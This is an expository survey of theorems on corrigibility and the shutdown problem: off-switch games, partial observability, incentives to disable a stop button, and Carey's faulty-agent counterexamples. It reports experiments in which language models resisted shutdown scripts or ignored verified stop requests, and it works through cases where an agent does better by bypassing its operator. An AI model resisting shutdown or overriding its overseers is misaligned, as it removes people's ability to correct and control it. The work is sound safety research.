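# Perfect-observation assumptions in formal results on corrigibility and shutdown

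## The shutdown problem and the four things someone has to observe

A corrigible AI agent lets humans stop, correct or modify it, and does not resist, deceive or manipulate them when they try. Researchers mostly study the simplest case, shutdown, in which a human has a stop button. They ask under what conditions the agent will stop when the button is pressed and not interfere with it. Over the past decade or so, they have proved a small number of theorems about this question, drawing on decision theory, game theory and the theory of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards).

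These theorems often assume that someone in the model observes something perfectly: the human knows what the agent's action will do, the agent knows the exact state of the world, or the human's button press reaches the agent intact. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that almost all earlier analysis of shutdown assumes the human sees the whole environment. Human operators rarely do, especially with the agents that worry people most, which may have more sensors and work much faster than their operators. How much of a guarantee holds without perfect observation depends on whose observation the proof assumed was perfect.

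### Why an agent might avoid being switched off

An agent cannot finish a task once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue that this gives expected utility maximisers, agents that choose the action with the highest average score on some utility function, an incentive to prevent their own shutdown, because for almost any such function the agent scores higher if it can keep operating.

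Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility from carrying on and 0 from being off, and thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. It can disable the button, but doing so uses up 1 unit of utility. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8 if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables it. In general, the agent gains by disabling the button whenever the chance of a press times the value of carrying on exceeds the utility lost by disabling it. The agent needs no fear of death or ill will to reach this result, which is the same whether its goal is to make coffee or do cancer research. The exceptions are goals that rate being off about as highly as carrying on.

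Two theorems are meant to make "almost any" precise. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that in many environments where the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which shutdown prevents. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider situations the agent never met in training. Suppose a reward function makes shutdown the best choice there. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for another state it can keep returning to means shutdown is no longer best. With n such states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n out of every n + 1 reward functions compatible with the training.

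The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people read too much into such results. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates the claim that something would help an agent reach a goal from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he does not rob banks to get it, because he has other goals too. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he also objects that Krakovna and Kramar count every training-compatible goal as equally likely, as if an agent learned nothing from training about situations it had not yet seen. That objection seems right, but it only weakens predictions about what trained systems will do. The design problem remains, because an agent that purely maximises a badly chosen function does have the incentive, and a designer would like a guarantee that it is absent.

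The experimental evidence is also mixed. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to accept shutdown cut this to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third, xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by spelling out how to comply, which suggests that some of it came from confusion about what the operators wanted.

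### The criteria of Soares and colleagues

The word "corrigible" entered the technical literature with four informal criteria from Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures such as stop buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage;
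4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The same paper also lists five requirements that a utility function must meet to solve the shutdown problem. Later authors sometimes merge this list with the first. The function must make the agent shut down if someone presses the button. It must give the agent no incentive to prevent a press and none to cause one. It must give the agent an incentive to build successors only so far as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it must make the agent pursue its normal goal. Soares and colleagues tried several constructions, including one that makes the agent indifferent to the button, but none met all five requirements.

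The first list explicitly includes honesty and repair, but the second has no separate entry for either. That omission matters here because what a human can see often depends on what the agent tells her.

### States, observations and beliefs

The remaining terms are easiest to explain with a small example. An agent is about to run a job that erases an old disk, and an operator sits by a stop button. Eight in ten such disks have a backup, and the other two hold the only copy of some records. Erasing a disk is worth 10 if it has a backup and −30 if it holds the only copy, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The agent can run the job, shut itself down, or wait, which means proposing the job and letting the operator either allow it or switch the agent off.

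A state describes everything that matters to the decision. Here there are two states, one where the disk has a backup and one where it holds the only copy. A policy assigns an action to whatever a party has seen. Expected utility is the payoff averaged over the states, weighted by probability. Always running the job has expected utility 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Anyone who could see the state would erase only the disks with a backup and average 0.8 × 10 = 8.

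Planning theory usually starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent may be uncertain what an action will do, but it always knows the current state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) write in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that the agent in an MDP has "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". Anyone who proves a theorem about MDPs, as Turner and colleagues do with their power-seeking theorem, therefore assumes that the agent observes the state perfectly.

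A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops this. It adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o) for the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent no longer knows the state, so it acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution b over states. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

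Suppose the agent searches for a backup before it erases anything. If a backup exists, the search always finds it. If none exists, an out-of-date index makes the search report one anyway a quarter of the time. The search doesn't change the disk, so the sum over T is just the old belief. A report of "found" has probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, and it lowers the belief that the disk holds an only copy from 0.2 to 0.05/0.85, about 6%. A report of "not found" raises that belief to certainty. Erasing whenever the search reports a backup averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 6.5, which is much better than 2 but still short of 8. On average, five disks in every hundred are only copies that the agent erases because the search wrongly reported a backup. Better reasoning would not prevent this, since the agent can't distinguish these disks from the safe ones.

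The search result is also private information, since the agent has it and the operator does not. The operator's reading of the agent's behaviour then depends on what each knows about the other. Game theorists call a fact mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. The fact is only mutual knowledge until a student says it aloud, which makes it common knowledge.

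Suppose the agent runs the job after "found" and waits after "not found". An operator who knows this policy can infer from the waiting alone that there is no backup, so she presses stop. An operator who thinks the agent always waits learns nothing from it. She still puts the chance of an only copy at 20%, values the job at 2, and allows it. The average falls from 6.5 back to 2, as if the agent had never searched. Models of shutdown games commonly rule this out by assumption. Garber and colleagues, for instance, assume that the structure of the game is common knowledge.

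### Four places where observation enters

A shutdown result can rely on any of four views, and they can fail separately.

1. The human's view of the state and of what the action will do. The operator needs to know whether a backup exists and what the job does to the disk. When this view fails, she allows a harmful job or stops a useful one, and an obedient agent carries out her mistake. The original off-switch game, a model of an agent that can wait for a human's approval, gives her everything the agent knows.

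2. The human's view of the agent, meaning its policy, its plans and its messages. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call a human vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, on her information, shutdown is better, and they work out "better" from the agent's actual policy, future behaviour included. When this view fails, she misreads a wait or a silence, or believes a false report.

3. The agent's view of the state. When this fails, a dangerous situation looks to the agent like a safe one and it behaves accordingly, as with the five disks.

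4. The agent's view of the stop signal, the input by which it learns that the human wants it to stop. In the model of Soares and colleagues, "Press" is a set of observations that the agent may receive, and the human's finger on the button is a separate event outside the formalism. When this view fails, she presses and the agent registers nothing or takes the signal for a fake, or else a forged signal stops it.

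Researchers can already measure failures in how an agent perceives the stop signal. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents doing software tasks and tested how seven language models responded. In the main runs, a model could check the request's digital signature. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of cases on the three sets of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on a set of command-line tasks. In smaller runs on those tasks without signatures, Qwen's rate was 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%. The researchers also hid stop requests in files that the models read during the tasks, which the models should ignore. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 planted ones; Fable 5 stopped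 for one and Qwen for none. A model that cannot tell who sent a request has to either ignore some genuine requests or obey some planted ones.

Poor observation does not explain all the non-compliance in these data. In the recorded sessions of human developers, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the signature, so the model continued despite having a signal verified as genuine.

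### Obedience, incentive and benefit

Writers on shutdown often conflate three questions: whether the agent obeys, whether it has a reason to resist, and whether the human ends up better off. A theorem may settle only one of them.

Obedience concerns behaviour. Carey and Everitt write H = 0 for a request to shut down and S = 0 for the event that the agent and any subagents it has created are actually off. An agent is obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the request is set to "stop" by intervention, whether or not the human would have made it. Because the request and the event are separate variables, they can describe an agent that receives the order and tries to comply, but fails because it earlier built subagents that nobody can switch off.

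An agent's incentives depend on what it stands to gain. An agent with an incentive to block the shutdown button may still obey because it has found no way to block it. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build such an agent, since it is safe only until it finds a way, so their five requirements for a utility function concern incentives. Carey and Everitt prefer a behavioural definition, partly because one can test it without looking inside the agent. ShutdownMod, a test of this kind, records what a model did and the reasons it gave, which may differ from what caused its behaviour.

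Benefit is the human's expected utility, E[U]. Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if E[U] is at least zero, the neutral level. A disobedient agent can still be beneficial. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it understands the user's values well enough to shut down whenever it should. In the disk example, an agent that could see the state and ignored the operator would get the full 8.

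An obedient agent can fail because its operator observes poorly. Suppose three disks in ten hold an only copy, but the operator still believes it is two in ten. She allows every job because she calculates that each is worth 2 on average, when the true average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. The agent would have stopped as soon as she pressed the button, and it had no reason to hinder her. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves more generally that, in a one-round game, some policies meet the shutdown criteria but leave the human worse off on average, while others violate the criteria and leave her better off.

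## The off-switch game when the human knows what the action is worth

The best-known argument that an agent could accept shutdown willingly rests on a theorem about a one-round game. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that can disable its off switch would prefer to leave it alone. In the model, the agent leaves the switch alone if it tries to maximise the human's utility, is unsure what that utility is, and treats the human's decision to press the switch as evidence about it. The human also has to be good at deciding when to press.

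### The game and the theorem

The agent is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. It moves first and has three options. If it acts without consulting her, the payoff is U. If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0. If it waits, it tells her the proposed action, and the payoff is U if she allows it and 0 if she switches the agent off. Both players receive the same payoff. The human knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it.

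Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Waiting then has an expected payoff of E[π(U)U]. Without her, the agent would take the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action exactly when it does no harm, so π(U) = 1 if U ≥ 0 and π(U) = 0 otherwise. This makes π(U)U equal to max(U, 0) for every value of U. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. So Δ cannot be negative, and waiting is never a mistake. Subtracting the two alternatives separately gives the exact size of the incentive:

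Δ = min( E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0), E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) )

The first term, the harm she prevents, is what waiting gains over acting at once. The second, the benefit she lets through, is what waiting gains over switching off. If the agent thinks the action might help and might harm, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best. In the disk job from the previous section, an agent that waits for an operator who knows whether there is a backup gains 0.2 × 30 = 6 over acting at once and 0.8 × 10 = 8 over switching off.

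Greater confidence that an action is good reduces the assistant's incentive to ask first but doesn't remove it. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user. If the assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, then booking is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so the assistant still asks but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

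The theorem depends on the link between the human's choice and U. If the switch instead let the action through at random, with a fixed probability p, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The agent's uncertainty about U matters too. If the agent is certain that U is positive, waiting gains nothing and loses U whenever the human wrongly presses the switch. If it is certain that U is negative, waiting loses whenever she wrongly allows the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that if the human can err, an agent certain of U has a reason to avoid waiting.

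### Where the proof assumes observation

The definition of π assumes perfect observation, because the human's policy takes U itself as its input. The rational policy changes from "stop" to "allow" exactly at U = 0, so the proof can replace π(U)U with max(U, 0). *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) makes the assumption explicit by adding a first move in which Nature picks U. The human observes this move and the agent does not.

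U depends on both what the human cares about and what the action will do. It's reasonable to assume that she knows what she cares about better than the agent does. But an operator who knows exactly how much she would mind losing the records still can't work out U unless she also knows whether the disk has a backup. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call U the human's "type", the game theory term for a player's private characteristics. This makes U sound like a fact about her preferences, but the proof also assumes she knows the action's consequences.

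"The Off-Switch Game" discusses differing information in a footnote. Even an agent that knew the human's utility function exactly would need an off switch, according to the footnote, because it could lack some fact about the world that she has and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. This is a good reason to keep the switch, but it only covers the case where the human has the missing fact. In the disk example, the agent may have the fact that the human lacks. Garber and colleagues built their partially observable version of the game to cover both cases.

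### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think an agent should always wait. They give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. To model less extreme cases they use a "softmax" human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin flip.

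As an illustration (the author's own), suppose that erasing an only copy costs 20 instead of 30, so that U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is then worth 8 − 4 = 4. Consider two values of β, with the operator knowing what every job is worth in both cases. With β = 10, she wrongly stops 27% of the good jobs and wrongly allows 12% of the bad ones, and waiting is worth about 5.4. With β = 20, the error rates rise to 38% and 27%, and waiting is worth about 3.9, so the agent does better to bypass her.

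If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive has a simple form:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′ is the slope of the human's policy, meaning how much more willing she becomes to allow the action as U rises, and C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because her decisions follow U, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second is what the agent would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. A designer could therefore strengthen the agent's incentive to wait by making it more uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of a tradeoff. In their simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and adding more uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but made the agent less useful.

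Wängberg and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on normal distributions or the softmax formula. Their "p-rational" human picks the better option with probability p and the worse one otherwise. Let g be the probability that the action is good, G its average value when it is good, and L its average harm when it is bad. Let p₊ be the probability that she decides correctly about a good action and p₋ the same for a bad one. Then waiting is worth

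g p₊ G − (1 − g)(1 − p₋) L

and acting at once beats waiting when g(1 − p₊)G > (1 − g)p₋L, that is, when the value of the good actions she would wrongly stop exceeds the harm of the bad ones she would rightly stop. (The theorem as printed has p₋ where it needs 1 − p₋, but the proof has the right term.) Wängberg and colleagues present this as covering any pattern of error. Strictly, it requires that her error rate not vary with the stakes among good actions or among bad ones, which rules out most cases of the softmax human.

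Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find another feature of this model counterintuitive. Wängberg and colleagues represent the human's mistakes as the choices of a second person who tries to minimise her utility. This is odd, but the calculation is still correct, because with only two options the wrong choice is always the one that minimises utility. Benavoli and colleagues instead give the human a noisy sense of which option she prefers, and let the agent estimate her utility from a record of her earlier choices. They again find that waiting is never worse if she is rational, and never best if she makes mistakes and the agent has no uncertainty. In their simulation of 1,000 games, an agent that kept only a single best estimate of her utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred to her.

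Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end with a limitation that matters more once the human makes mistakes. In their game, her decision is the agent's only source of information about U. An agent with another source might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. In the disk example, the agent has less reason to wait for the same operator as it learns more. Before any search, if erasing an only copy is valued at −20, the agent prefers waiting as long as the operator errs in fewer than one case in three. If it runs the search described earlier, which wrongly reports a backup for five disks in every hundred, and erases whenever the search reports a backup, it averages 8 − 0.05 × 20 = 7. Asking the operator after each such report is better only if she errs in fewer than one case in nine. After a perfect search, the agent would do worse by asking an operator who made any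 mistakes about good jobs.

### Mistakes and partial sight

A human who sees the state poorly differs from one who makes mistakes, as the following calculation, also the author's own, shows.

Keep the job that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The operator can no longer see whether there is a backup. Instead she has an indicator light that gives the right answer with probability q, whichever state the disk is in. If she simply obeys the light, waiting is worth

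0.8 × q × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 20 = 12q − 4

This is 4.4 at an accuracy of 0.7 and 3.8 at 0.65. Acting at once is worth 4, so the agent would wait for her at 0.7 and bypass her at 0.65.

A rational operator who knew that eight disks in ten have a backup would ignore the weaker light's warnings. At an accuracy of 0.65, a warning lowers the probability of a backup from 80% to about 68%. The job is then worth 0.68 × 10 − 0.32 × 20, or roughly 0.5. Since this is still positive, she allows every job, with or without a warning, and waiting is worth exactly as much as acting. At an accuracy of 0.7, a warning makes the expected value negative, and she is right to press stop.

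| Accuracy of the light | Waiting, if she obeys the light | Waiting, if she is rational | Acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

This holds in general. Let O be whatever the human observes. If she is rational, she allows the action when E[U | O] ≥ 0, so waiting is worth the average of max(E[U | O], 0). That average is at least max(E[U], 0), for the same reason as before, with E[U | O] in place of U. Noise in her observations lowers the value of waiting, possibly until waiting gains nothing, but it doesn't make waiting worse than acting.

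The argument requires that the agent know nothing relevant that the human doesn't. Garber and colleagues call this having redundant observations, and prove that the agent can then always wait without loss, even if the human sees the state poorly. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent has private information. If the agent has checked the disk and knows there is a backup, acting is worth 10, while waiting for a rational operator with the 0.7 light is worth only 7, because she will wrongly stop three such jobs in ten.

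The guarantee can also fail when the human misuses a noisy signal, as the operator does when she obeys the 0.65 light. To the agent, she looks the same as a p-rational operator who sees every disk clearly but picks the wrong option 35% of the time. Both allow 65% of the good jobs and 35% of the bad ones, so the agent has the same incentive to bypass either. But telling the first operator how many disks have backups would fix the problem without a better light.

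### Answers that reach the agent garbled

Noise can also enter after the human has made up her mind. The agent may mishear her, or she may not say what she prefers. Neth takes the confident hotel assistant and supposes that, with probability ε, the user's answer is the opposite of her true preference. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, against 40 for booking outright, so the assistant should book without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2%, even if the user knows exactly what she wants.

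Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to a standard result about the value of information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. It says that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by learning something for free before it chooses. Neth points out that an agent that defers is bound by the user's answer, whereas one that only learns the answer can still do what it likes. At ε = 0.02, listening and then choosing freely is worth 40, because the assistant would book whatever she said. Deferring is worth slightly less. Good's theorem still holds here, but it doesn't imply that the agent will defer.

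Neth also doubts that real agents would satisfy the conditions of Good's theorem. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information because it could be misleading, and designers might have good reasons to build such agents. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents will approximate it, and if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information.

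One could reply that an agent *should* discount an unreliable answer, just as the rational operator ignores the weak light. Neth accepts that the agent is rational from its own point of view. But whether it defers then depends on its prior, its initial beliefs about what people want. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't need to specify human preferences correctly, since the agent would defer anyway. A correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. Neth disputes the suggestion that failures to defer would be rare, because misleading signals are common, and adds that a single failure could be irreversible, as in Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

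The assistant expects bypassing the user at ε = 0.02 to save only about 0.3 units out of 40, so this failure would be harmless if the assistant's beliefs were right.

### An agent with the wrong reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) examines what happens when they are wrong. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the family of games that includes the off-switch game. In these games, an agent learns a human's utility from her behaviour. In Carey's setup, the human observes the state at every step and recommends an action, and the agent then observes both the state and her recommendation. Only the human knows θ, a number that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and determines what she values.

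In the simplest game, a safe route has a payoff of 1 and a risky route has a payoff of 2 − 52θ, so the risky route is slightly better if θ = 0 but has a payoff of −50 if θ = 1. With probability 10%, a programming error has flipped a sign and the agent believes the risky route's payoff is 2 + 52θ. This faulty agent expects either 2 or 54 from the risky route, both more than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. The agent is faulty and θ = 1 in 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to the human's expected payoff. Since the payoff is never more than 2, her expected payoff is negative whatever she does. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the agent treats a request to shut down as more evidence about θ.

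Carey then tries some repairs. Hard-coding the agent to obey shutdown orders works at first. The human orders the safe route and shuts the agent down if it takes the other one, which gives her 0.9 on average. But if there is a path around the place where she can press the button, the faulty agent takes it, because even a human who errs less than 1% of the time might press the button. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound agent shut down. Compensating the agent for what it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the button loses it 0.01 and fails if avoiding the button gains it 0.01.

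The off-switch theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs about U are correct, so these games don't contradict it. One reply is that any design fails if someone implements it badly enough. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) had already offered a more constructive answer. It found that an agent obeys too little if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant extras, so designers should err towards richer models. It also proposed that the agent obey for an initial period while checking whether its model predicts the human's orders, and go on obeying if the model fails to predict them.

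Carey gives a counterexample to this check. Suppose the agent's software confuses a better action with a worse one. The human keeps ordering the better one, the agent records every order as correctly predicted, and once the trial period ends it performs the worse one forever. If the better action was shutting down, it never shuts down. Giving the human more information would not help, because she already sees everything and it is the agent that misperceives her order. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, combined with an agent that has no incentive to remove it. Carey calls such a system feasible within the CIRL framework but does not construct one. The argument seems strong to the extent that people want an off switch for when the rest of the system has gone wrong.

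### When asking has a price

The original game also assumes that asking is free. If each question has a cost c, the agent waits only if Δ is at least c. In the original example, the agent would ask the disk operator who knows the state at any cost up to 6, but the confident hotel assistant stops asking once a question costs more than 0.5. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave dropped this assumption in 2022, and Garber and colleagues credit them with showing that the main results need free feedback. Benavoli and colleagues prove the sharper result that an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human, if messages have any cost. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, includes separate costs for asking and for overseeing.

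Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for many rounds. If the human presses stop after the first proposal, the agent learns that this action is bad but nothing about other actions it might propose. It prefers to stay on so that it can propose them. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, which rejects the proposal but leaves the agent running. If she still chooses shutdown, the agent can infer that it has nothing better to offer.

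No such repair removes the burden of asking, and it isn't obvious that anyone should want one that does. An assistant that asked permission before every keystroke would satisfy the theorem and be useless. An agent that asks only when it has real doubts is more useful and may be nearly as safe, provided it is uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) accordingly limits the case for deference to agents that are really uncertain of their objectives, with well-calibrated uncertainty and a rational human. Carey's faulty agent is uncertain about θ, but it doesn't consider that it might have a sign error.

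## The off-switch game when human and agent see different things

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the agent knows. In practice, each usually knows something the other doesn't. For example, a coding agent may have found a bug that its user doesn't know about, while only the user knows what machine the code will run on. Garber and colleagues built the partially observable off-switch game to cover such cases. They find that even when the human is rational and the agent shares her goals, the agent sometimes does best by acting without asking her.

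### The game

The game has a hidden state S, which includes any relevant facts about the human's preferences. Nature draws S from a prior distribution that both players know. The human then receives an observation Oᴴ and the agent an observation Oᴬ. The joint distribution of the two observations depends on S, so they can be correlated.

As in the original game, the agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human's answer, and waiting doesn't reduce either player's payoff. Both players receive uₐ(S) if the action goes through and uₒ(S) if it doesn't.

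Garber and colleagues study optimal policy pairs, the pairs of human and agent policies with the highest expected payoff. Neither player needs to randomise, because every randomised optimal pair is a mixture of deterministic optimal pairs. Optimality is a generous standard here because it treats the two players as if they had agreed on the best joint plan beforehand.

### Deleting some files

In the File Deletion game, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on 1.0 or modern code that works only on 2.0. Only the agent knows which it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

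| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Working code is worth more on version 2.0 because that system is faster. Modern code crashes a 1.0 machine, while legacy code on 2.0 just fails to delete the files. Each of the four combinations of code type and system version has probability 1/4.

Suppose the agent always waits. The user can't see the code, so her answer can depend only on her version. On 1.0, allowing the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. The code runs only in the bottom row of the table, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

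Now let her keep the same answers, but have the agent run legacy code immediately and wait only when it has modern code. The code then runs in every cell except the one with the crash, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair does as well. The user has only four possible policies, so one can check this by finding the agent's best reply to each:

| User's answer on 1.0 | User's answer on 2.0 | Agent's best move with legacy code | Agent's best move with modern code | Expected payoff |
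|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Allow | Run it | Wait | 7/4 |
| Allow | Stop | Wait | Run it or switch off | 3/4 |
| Allow | Allow | Run it or wait | Any | 1/2 |
| Stop | Stop | Run it | Any | 1/2 |

If the agent asked about legacy code, the user would stop it on 1.0, where it works, and allow it on 2.0, where it fails. Asking is therefore worth −1/2 on average, while running the code is worth 1 and switching off is worth 0. The user is acting rationally, since her answers are right for modern code and she can't tell which kind of code a question is about. The agent could fix this by telling her which code it has, but the game gives it no way to send a message.

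Neither player should decide alone, either. The user gets 1 if the agent leaves every decision to her, and the agent gets 1/2 if it never consults her. Someone who could see both the version and the code would get (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the optimal pair comes within 1/4 of that.

### When one side has nothing to add

As the previous section explained, an agent with redundant observations can always wait without loss. The agent's observations Oᴬ are redundant if they are independent of S given Oᴴ (Oᴬ ⊥ S | Oᴴ).

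The human doesn't have to know exactly what the agent saw. For example, the agent's observation could be a copy of hers with unpredictable noise added. She still learns nothing more about the state from the agent's move, so the pair can do no better than let her choose the larger of E[uₐ | Oᴴ] and E[uₒ | Oᴴ] every time.

The original theorem is a special case in which the human observes U and the agent observes nothing, so the agent's observations are trivially redundant. The general result is weaker in one respect, because redundancy alone guarantees only that waiting is at least as good as the alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that waiting is strictly best when the action might help and might harm.

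The argument also works with the roles reversed. If the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent never waits. This is uncomfortable because a very capable agent might come to know both the facts and its user's preferences better than she can express them. In that case, the theorem that supports deferring to a better-informed human would also support an agent that never defers to her.

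An agent that never needs to wait may still do so. When the human has nothing to add, the agent could switch itself off whenever the action looks bad and wait whenever it looks good, with the human always saying yes. The payoff would be the same and she would keep a working switch. But her approval would not be a real check on the agent's judgment, and the plan fails if she follows her own weaker evidence instead, like the disk operator whose indicator light led her to stop three good jobs in ten. In the File Deletion game, no such plan is optimal because the user has to stop modern code on 1.0 herself.

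Garber and colleagues also prove a version for single observations. Suppose some of the disk agent's search results also appear on the operator's screen, and the agent knows which ones. The agent loses nothing by waiting after a result that the operator has also seen, whatever it does after the other results. Conversely, it loses nothing by deciding on its own whenever it can work out from its own observation exactly what the operator has observed.

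### Better information never lowers the best payoff

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Garber and colleagues define what it means for one side to learn more in terms of garbling, which means replacing the players' observations with new ones that depend on the old ones and on chance. Replacing an exact version number with its first digit is a garbling, and so is making a sensor give the wrong reading one time in ten.

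A garbling is independent if it scrambles each player's observation separately. It is coordinated if it is a random mixture of independent garblings, for example when a coin flip unrelated to the state decides which of two kinds of noise both players get. A set of observations A is more informative than a set B if a coordinated garbling turns A into B. A is more informative *for the human* if the garbling affects only her observations, and likewise for the agent.

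The restriction to coordinated garblings is necessary because some garblings pass information between the players. Suppose the state is a pair of fair coin flips, and the action is worth 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If the human sees one coin and the agent sees the other, their best expected payoff is 3/4. If the human instead sees only a report of whether the coins differ, and the agent sees nothing, each new observation is a function of the old pair, so the change counts as a garbling. But the best expected payoff rises to 1, because the report combines what the two players saw separately.

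With that case excluded, more informative observations never lower the payoff of the optimal pair, because players with better observations could always add the noise themselves and play as before. This follows from a theorem in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010).

Garber and colleagues also state the converse, that one set of observations is at least as good in every off-switch game *only if* it is more informative. This is harder to prove. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) proves a similar equivalence for teams, using games in which each player has one action for each possible observation. In an off-switch game the human has only two answers, however much she can observe, and yes-or-no decisions don't reveal every difference between two sources of information. The examples below don't need the converse.

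### Asking a better-informed human less often

One might expect an agent to ask more often as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show that this can fail, using a File Deletion game with three equally likely versions. Type A code works on 1.0 and 2.0, type B code works on 1.1 and 2.0, and the agent knows which type it has. The payoffs for running the code are:

| User's version | Type A | Type B |
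|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

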